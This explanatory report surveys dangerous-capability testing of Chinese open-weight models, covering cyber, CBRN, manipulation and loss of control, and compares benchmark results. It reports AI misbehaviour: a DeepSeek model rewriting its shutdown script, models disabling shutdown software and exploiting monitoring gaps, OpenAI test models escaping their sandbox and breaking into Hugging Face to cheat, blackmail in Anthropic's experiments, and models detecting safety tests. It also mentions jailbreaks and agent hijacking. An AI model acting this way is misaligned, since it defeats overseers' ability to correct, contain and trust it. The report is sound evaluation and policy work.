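# Dangerous-capability evaluations of Chinese open-weight AI models

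## What is being tested, and why do open weights matter?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause it through its own actions. Government institutes, AI companies and independent researchers run these tests on the most advanced language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of those models now come from Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba. Unlike the leading American companies, these developers publish the weights of most of their best models.

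Weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through a service that the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but Hall notes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that this label is imprecise, because developers usually don't publish their training data and code.

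Four other terms come up in almost every test. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, on average a little shorter than an English word. An agent is a model with software that lets it take many steps, such as running programs or browsing the web, without a person's instruction at each one. A refusal is a response in which a model declines a request. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording or presenting a request so that the model complies when it would normally refuse.

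### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Evaluators run three different kinds of test on these models, and a result from one kind cannot stand in for a result from another.

A capability evaluation aims to measure the most a model can do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports how often models succeeded at 70 short hacking exercises, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens (units of text the model reads or writes) per attempt. To bring out a model's full ability, evaluators put work into elicitation, which can mean better prompts, useful tools, a larger token budget or further training. Without that work, a score is closer to a lower bound. UK AISI made no special elicitation effort for the open-weight models and thinks its figures probably understate their abilities slightly.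 Refusals can also lower a score, because a task the model declines counts the same as one it could not do.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, defines a capability as dangerous only if it removes or lowers a real obstacle between someone and a plausible way of doing harm. Whether it does so depends on who is using the model and what they already have. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a novice without centrifuges or fissile material, but it might be of some use to a state programme that owns the equipment. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means available. Most benchmarks measure only whether the model completes a task, so a high score is not enough to show that a capability is dangerous without separate evidence of uplift.

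A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In November 2026, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, tested whether a DeepSeek model would tamper with the script that could shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite the script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Any current model can easily edit a short script, so this result provides almost no information about capability.

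A safeguard evaluation measures how reliably a model or service refuses or blocks harmful requests. The evaluator sends such requests, first plainly and then with jailbreaks, and counts how many get a useful answer. UK AISI encountered safeguards incidentally when DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused the hacking exercises, mainly those in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Refusals like these are a model-level safeguard, because the developer trains them into the model. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account controls that a provider runs around the model. The gap between Concordia AI's two figures comes from system-level safeguards.

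A model can appear dangerous on one of the three kinds of result and safe on another. For example, an obedient model that is very good at hacking is dangerous when a criminal uses it, and a model that often disobeys its instructions may be too weak to do much damage.

### The four domains of risk

The tests cover four domains: cyber attack, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists the same four as "specified systemic risks" in an appendix (GPAI means general-purpose AI). The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones and widespread enough to have a significant impact on the European market.

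The Code is one voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the Act. The independent experts who led the drafting expected the systemic-risk obligations to bind only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary that companies following the Code must always assess the four specified risks and then look for others. The list had precedents, including OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy.

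The CBRN domain covers attacks and accidents with weapons that can kill on a very large scale. A model could add to this risk by helping people who could not otherwise make or use such a weapon, or by increasing the damage that already capable people could do. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* counts help at any stage towards this risk, from designing or acquiring the weapon to releasing it. Even with this help, an attacker would still need materials, laboratories and practical skill.

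Cyber offence means large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure. The Code's examples are automatically discovering software flaws, writing exploits (programs or inputs that use a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants), using AI during an operation, and attacking at greater scale. Because these attacks take place entirely on computers, evaluators can imitate them more closely than they can imitate work in a weapons laboratory.

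The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. It covers harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and singles out long conversations and cases where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. Models can now produce propaganda easily, but reaching people who trust the source is harder, as CSIS notes. A test of persuasive text does not measure whether propaganda would reach such people.

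Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and it can happen without a malicious user. According to the Code, the risk comes from behaviour such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. It depends on both capability and propensity, meaning whether a model can evade its operators and whether it tends to do so. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case that involved both. Models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing AI models. They obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test.

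The Code also lists sources of these risks. They include a model's capabilities and propensities, as well as the circumstances in which people use it. Among those circumstances are "release and distribution strategies" and how easily someone could remove the guardrails, both of which change when a developer publishes the weights.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Every request to a closed model passes through its developer's servers. The developer can log requests, filter both requests and answers, and ban accounts that show suspicious patterns of use. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer can adjust the safeguards for all users at once. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can take it offline.

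None of this works on a copy that someone else has downloaded. The developer does not see the requests and has no account to ban. It can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working and people can pass them on. UK AISI describes these losses as permanent and, for models with dangerous capabilities, the resulting risk of misuse as irreversible. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but anyone who has them can often undo it easily. A developer can also change the training data before release. Moonshot AI reduced the hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

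Many open-weight models are also available through a hosted service. DeepSeek, for instance, offers weights for download and runs its own chat service and API. A test of the hosted service covers the model together with any filters around it. Testing the downloaded weights covers the model alone, which is a better guide to what a determined attacker would have. Even then, the attacker can retrain the model, so its refusals and other behaviors may not last, but the attacker would want to keep its capabilities.

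The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a personal computer has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which fill about 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each. In practice, running such a model means owning or renting specialised servers, or using a company that hosts it. A hosting company may add its own filters, but the developer does not control whether it does.

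The benefits of open weights come from the same independence. An organisation can run the model on its own machines, so confidential data never reaches the developer. The model changes only when its user changes it, whereas the provider of a closed model can alter or retire it. Users can also adapt the model to their needs. For example, Sea-Lion v4, a multilingual model released in Singapore in 2025 for Southeast Asian languages, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

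Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run, for attackers as well as evaluators. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on one of UK AISI's simulated networks costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Researchers also benefit, because some safety research requires direct access to the weights. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers of closed models give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Because of restrictions that also hinder attackers, the models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

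### The main models

DeepSeek brought Chinese open-weight models to worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Their use has grown a great deal since. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, the largest share of any country, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many models, were Chinese and open-weight.

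These are the models that matter most for the evaluations, with the newest releases from the same companies:

| Developer | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash-1017 | October 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026, weights by early November |
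| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | later in 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | April 2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | preview in July 2026, with weights to follow |

A developer can release a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Until then, evaluators could reach the model only through a service. Xinhua described K3 as the largest open-weight model to date, and the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

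Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with much more of the training that follows the initial learning from text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November.

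Alibaba's Qwen models come in many sizes and are the ones other developers most often build on. In March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more user-made variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Among other Chinese companies, Tencent released Hy4 and the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.5 in November 2026.

It is less certain that DeepSeek will publish the weights of its most capable future models. On 3 December 2026 the company issued a risk policy that requires separate approvals for a model's hosted service and its open weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with leading closed models and with the strongest model already available to download, ChinaTechNews reports. The second comparison roughly measures uplift, because a new release adds little to what an attacker can do if an equally capable model can already be downloaded.

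## Who has tested these models, and for which risks?

Government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have published tests of Chinese open-weight models. So have non-profits, security firms, the American developer Anthropic and several organisations in China. Almost all of them tested hacking ability, and there is much less public evidence on the other three domains.

### Government institutes

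The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has published the longest series of tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate the leading Chinese models and to assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could come with using them. Its first results, published in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1. CAISI compared these with four American models on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

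Besides cyber and general ability, CAISI tested how often jailbreaks worked on the DeepSeek models, how easily an attacker could hijack agents built on them, and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email, which the agent then follows. Hijacking mainly endangers the people who use the model, so it falls outside the four domains. The test of party narratives was not a test of harmful manipulation either, because CAISI scored what the models wrote, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

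The next two evaluations were narrower. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics and censorship in November 2025, and published the results in December. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas, of which only cyber is a risk domain. Both evaluations included science questions, but these came from general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A high score on these tests is weak evidence that a model could help with a weapon.

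For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the model's cyber ability and its vulnerability to agent hijacking. It also sent the model malicious cyber requests and sensitive biological questions to see how many it would answer. The biology test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model that answers every question gets the worst possible score for its safeguards, even if half of the answers are wrong.

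UK AISI has published only cyber results on Chinese open-weight models. It describes its analysis of hacking exercises and simulated networks as its first public work on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It also tested Kimi K3 with CAISI, and the two institutes released their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot AI published the weights. The institutes call this assessment preliminary (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, they ran only two of their cyber tests, a benchmark of exploit development and a simulated company network.

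Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, has tested these models only for exploit development. On 2 October 2026 it compared GLM-5.2 with two Claude models and concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, in August, and others had reported that it was much better at hacking. The institute tested GLM-5.3 in the same way and on 30 October published a score more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute also cites a score that CAISI published for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark.

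### Companies, non-profits and Chinese organisations

The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep tested GLM-5.2 within about ten days of its release in June 2026, on benchmarks of security investigation and of finding software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Irregular, which specialises in testing AI models for hacking ability, ran the model on hardware it controlled. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests: short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios, and an open-ended search for flaws in real targets.

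Two American organisations looked at other risks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the research non-profit FAR.AI tried to get past DeepSeek V4 Pro's built-in safeguards with requests about CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and terrorism. Anthropic tested 16 models, including DeepSeek's R1, in its *Agentic Misalignment* experiments of June 2025. It gave each model a job in an invented company, then threatened to replace it or gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's, to see whether it would commit blackmail or leak secrets.

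In China, the widest-ranging tests come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also develops its own models, and from Concordia AI. A third group, Fangcun AI, tested DeepSeek's latest model in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs an official programme of safety assessments for which Chinese companies can register, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes.

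### Which risks the tests cover

The table groups the main public evaluations by type of evaluator. "Refusals" means the evaluator measured whether the model would answer, not how capable it was.

| Evaluator | Model | Published | Domains covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Cyber; refusals of malicious requests |
| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cyber |
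| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Cyber |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber; biology (refusals) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | By October 2026 | Cyber |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and others | 2026 | Cyber |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.2, then GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Cyber (exploit development) |
| Graphistry; Semgrep | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Cyber |
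| Irregular | GLM-5.2 | 2026 | Cyber |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | 2026 | Cyber; biology |
| FAR.AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CBRN, cyber and terrorism (refusals) |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek R1, among 16 models | June 2025 | Loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese and Western models | July 2025 | Cyber; biology and chemistry; manipulation; loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese and Western models | February 2026 | Cyber; manipulation; loss of control |
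| Fangcun AI | DeepSeek's latest model | October 2026 | Loss of control |
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | November 2026 | Cyber; biology and chemistry; manipulation; loss of control |

Fifteen of the 17 rows include cyber, and for nine of them it is the only domain. One reason is that a program can check whether an exploit works, whereas equally direct evidence about biological weapons would require laboratories, volunteers and strict security. Another is that outsiders have more tools for testing cyber than for any other domain. For example, ExploitBench, the exploit-development benchmark that CAISI, UK AISI and Japan's institute all used, is a public set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University.

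Five rows of the table cover biology or chemistry. Only three of those evaluators, SaferAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, measured what the models know or can do. CAISI and FAR.AI measured refusals. CAISI may well have done more testing in private, since a government has good reason not to publish a detailed test of weapons knowledge. But governments have published almost nothing about whether a Chinese model could help someone make a biological weapon.

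No government evaluation in the table covers manipulation or loss of control. All three rows on manipulation come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and four of the five on loss of control come from Chinese organisations. This is odd, because the American and British governments warn about Chinese models most often. One likely explanation is that CAISI's mandate concentrates on national security and competition with China.

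The evaluations in the table barely cover radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI is the only evaluator to include them by name, and it tested refusals. DeepSeek and Concordia AI both define the domain as chemical and biological risk only. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material that states guard closely, so an evaluator with limited money may reasonably look at biology first, but that doesn't establish what the models can do.

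The table also covers models unevenly. Evaluators have concentrated on DeepSeek and, since June 2026, on GLM-5.2, which appears in six rows. Alibaba's Qwen has no row of its own, even though other developers build on it more than on any other family. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since early November 2026, does not appear.

### How the broad studies work

Three organisations tested several domains together, and each had a different way of deciding what a result means.

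Shanghai AI Laboratory starts by describing how harm could happen in terms of the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. The environment is where the model works and what it can reach, such as a company's network or a laboratory's ordering system. The threat source is who or what starts the harm, which can be a criminal, a careless user or the model itself. The enabling capability is the skill without which the harm could not happen. For example, a model that writes good exploits poses a different risk when used by a ransomware gang with access to a hospital's computers than when used in a closed test environment.

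The laboratory's July 2025 report applied this method to seven areas. Three were cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation. The other four concerned the behaviour of AI systems themselves: strategic deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each area, the laboratory proposed two thresholds, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks a level of risk it considers intolerable.

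The two lines create three zones. In the green zone, below the yellow line, a developer can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment. In the red zone, past the red line, it should suspend development or deployment. In July 2025 the laboratory placed every model in the green or yellow zone.

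In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, examining five of the seven areas in more detail and leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. The omission of biological and chemical risks matters more, because the 2025 results could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for these risks, and the models were improving quickly.

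Thresholds of this kind are meant to show whether a model is dangerous, not just how it compares with American models. CAISI usually reports how many months a Chinese model is behind, but a model eight months behind can still be dangerous if the leading models are dangerous enough. The weakness of the Shanghai method is that there is little experience to guide where the thresholds are set, and another laboratory could place the same model in a different zone.

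SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that serves both legitimate research and weapons, and compared its results with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It also counted refusals, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, describes GLM-5.2 as a few months behind the two American models in ability.

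Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it. The refusals are informative about Anthropic's safeguards, but they leave the comparison of abilities incomplete. CAISI avoided this problem in its study of GLM-5.2 because it had versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that a slightly weaker model can be more dangerous if it helps everyone who asks. SaferAI therefore measured both abilities and refusals on the same tasks. Many of the cyber-only studies report abilities but not refusals.

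The newest and widest study is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also tests the model's safeguards by deliberately attacking them. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813 with and without system-level safeguards, and compared it with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, it found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas.

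DeepSeek commissioned and paid for this study. According to Concordia AI, the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through an API and saw only its inputs and outputs, which limits what the study can show about an attacker who retrains the downloaded weights.

Concordia AI also checked whether the scores could be misleading. It looked for test questions that the model might have seen in training, and read the logs for refusals, shortcuts and signs that the model knew it was being tested. Such signs were frequent on two benchmarks, including one that tests resistance to shutdown, and Concordia AI advises caution with those results. The research group Neo Research raised the same concern about Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in June 2026. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are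 learning to detect safety tests* explains that a model that passes a test because it has recognised it is harder to deal with than one that fails.

### What Chinese developers publish themselves

Chinese developers regularly publish scores for coding and mathematics but seldom publish anything about safety. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 models had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to that particular model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

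These figures may miss tests that the companies ran but did not publish. They also cover 857 releases going back to 2021, when the models were far weaker, so the low share across all releases could differ from the share among the most capable models. A more useful figure would be the number of flagship models from the past year that had a result for each of the four domains.

Z.ai reported no results on cyber ability, agent security or safeguards for its flagship model GLM-5.2, according to CAISI, which compared the company's results with its own. Z.ai did publish coding scores, and described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The Next Web reported that the company had no published safety framework for the model and did not answer TechCrunch's questions about it.

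Z.ai disclosed more about its next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench and CyberGym, and delayed releasing the weights to allow for a safety evaluation. The ExploitBench score was about 8.70 out of 16. Japan's AI Safety Institute later measured 8.34, close enough to suggest that Z.ai's figure was honest. Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but a test is still needed to show how well this precaution worked.

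DeepSeek has made the most extensive written commitments to testing. Its risk policy of 3 December 2026 commits it to evaluating cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy provides for tests of capability, propensity and how well safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Before releasing any weights, the policy says, DeepSeek will run tests in all four domains without the filters on its servers.

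How much further scrutiny a model gets depends on its tier, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each domain:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek can release the weights under its standard procedure.
- L2: the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but has not reached the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must also compare the risk with its red lines, reduce it where necessary and get the approval of its ethics committee.
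- L3: the model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release the weights only if the analysis shows a margin of safety below the red line.

Separate tiers are a sensible precaution because a model can be behind on average and still lead in one domain. The policy combines these tiers, which are relative to other models, with red lines that are meant to be absolute. For the red lines, DeepSeek refers to a framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote jointly. One of these two organizations also tests DeepSeek's models for a fee, which is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the tests, although it does not make the findings wrong.

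DeepSeek's future model cards, the documents that accompany a release, must state which risks the company evaluated and why it published the model. But ChinaTechNews reports that the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models, and that it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek could therefore keep private the evidence that outsiders would most want to check for an L3 model. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need.

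Chinese law has put little pressure on developers to test for these risks. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, told reporters that the country's AI rules focus on political content and social stability more than on catastrophic misuse in cyber or biology. In the United States, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly not yet open-weight ones.

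The companies that host Chinese models for customers could also test them, but there is little sign that they do. When Microsoft began offering DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, it said it had tested the model. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, no other major provider has publicly said this about a particular Chinese model. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, and it leaves testing to the customer.

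### Did Western governments test too late?

In the same Just Security article, a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department complains that much of the international AI policy community scrutinised American models closely and gave China "a free pass". According to the article, UK AISI has existed since 2023, but its many publications covered only American systems until 2026. The article also says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat for months inside the Commerce Department because its leadership could not decide what to do with them.

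The dates support the second charge. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and CAISI first published an evaluation of it at the end of September. By then people had been downloading the model for eight months, and DeepSeek had released two successors. In July, Shanghai AI Laboratory had published the first version of its study, which covered a wider range of risks, about two months before the American government published anything on DeepSeek.

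UK AISI has a partial answer to the first charge. Its analysis of GLM-5.2 mentions internal evaluations of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and gives a figure for how far those models were behind. So UK AISI was testing open-weight models well before it published anything about them. Both cases suggest the delay was mostly in publication. That may not matter much to a minister who receives the results privately, but it does matter to a hospital that has to decide how quickly to fix its software without having seen them.

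Publication has since become much faster. CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release, and finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days. The joint test of Kimi K3 took seven days. The former State Department official sees the Kimi K3 test as proof that governments can work quickly when they have clear direction. The article proposes regular joint assessments by close allies and a budget of $60 million a year for CAISI, including money for routine tests of Chinese models.

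Faster assessments have covered fewer risks, however. The Kimi K3 assessment was the fastest and also one of the narrowest, with two cyber tests and none in other domains. Concordia AI's study covered five risk areas but came out on 26 November 2026, more than three months after the date that "0813" in the model's name appears to indicate. Because released weights can't be recalled, a narrow result before release may be more useful than a thorough one afterwards. The obvious way to get thorough results before release is for developers to give evaluators earlier access, but only nine of the 857 Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis reviewed had any published safety result by launch day.

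## How good are the models at finding and exploiting software flaws?

Large programs nearly always contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability, or simply a flaw. A flaw does no damage by itself. Someone has to find it, work out which input triggers it, and then build an exploit. The public tests cover different parts of this work, which form a ladder of four skills:

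- Solving a set puzzle: the model breaks into a small program or website that someone built for practice.
- Reproducing a known flaw: the model gets real software and a description of a flaw, and writes an input that triggers it. Usually the program crashes.
- Building a partial exploit: the model turns the crash into limited control, such as reading memory that should be out of reach.
- Running arbitrary code: the model makes the target carry out any instructions the attacker likes.

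The best Chinese open-weight models now reproduce known flaws about as well as the leading closed models do. They are much worse than those models at exploiting flaws to run arbitrary code, although GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap considerably in August 2026.

### Puzzles and short exercises

Cybench, an early benchmark for AI agents, has 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four security competitions. The "flag" is a hidden piece of text, and finding it proves that the player got in. CAISI now classes Cybench as a historical benchmark and uses the results to help place older and newer models on one scale.

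CAISI also built a harder set, CTF-Archive, from 285 challenges on a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of them, compared with 48.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 65.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview is a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 32%, is an estimate, because CAISI ran that model on only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to estimate its results on the rest.

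The 70 short exercises from UK AISI cover similar topics, including web applications, cryptography and reverse engineering. UK AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both about four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. With only eight expert exercises, the test can't show small differences between models at that level.

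UK AISI also compared costs on the exercises that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per exercise, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Puzzles are limited as evidence because each one has a solution by design, often in a small amount of code. Real software can run to millions of lines, most of which have no flaws.

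### Reproducing known flaws

CyberGym tests models on 1,507 flaws that developers have already fixed in 188 real software projects. For each flaw, the model gets a written description and the code from before the fix. It writes an input that should trigger the flaw, runs it, looks at the result and tries again. The scoring program then runs the input on the old and fixed versions, and counts a success only if the flaw shows up in the old version and not in the fixed one. This rules out inputs that crash the program for unrelated reasons.

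CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw to look for, so Z.ai is generous in calling it a test of "vulnerability discovery". noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical analysis of the model's launch, makes the same objection. It also cites an experiment from the CyberGym paper that came closer to real discovery, in which agents searched for flaws without a particular target. The agents produced 759 crashes, and people reviewing these by hand confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes. A model that scores 80% on CyberGym can reproduce four in five of the flaws described to it, but that is no reason to expect it to find the same share of the flaws in an unfamiliar program.

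Scores on CyberGym also depend heavily on the token budget. SaferAI, the non-profit that compared GLM-5.2 with American models, gave GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 the same 101 CyberGym tasks with budgets of 2, 10 and 50 million tokens. These are the results at the two ends:

| Model | 2 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 36.6% (37 tasks) | 76.2% (77 tasks) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.4% (56 tasks) | 88.1% (89 tasks) |

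GLM-5.2 solved three quarters of the tasks with the larger budget, more than twice as many as it solved with 2 million tokens. It also solved 21 more than GPT-5.5 did with the smaller budget. An evaluator who tested GLM-5.2 only with 2 million tokens would have underestimated it, because it failed most of the tasks at that budget.

Measured by the odds of success (successes divided by failures), GLM-5.2 did not catch up with GPT-5.5 when both models had more tokens. At 2 million tokens, GPT-5.5 had 56 successes and 45 failures, and GLM-5.2 had 37 and 64, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 2.2 times as good. At 50 million tokens, GPT-5.5 had 89 successes and 12 failures, and GLM-5.2 had 77 and 24, a ratio of about 2.3. The gap in tasks solved did shrink, from 19 to 12, but odds are a fairer comparison because GPT-5.5 had fewer unsolved tasks left to gain.

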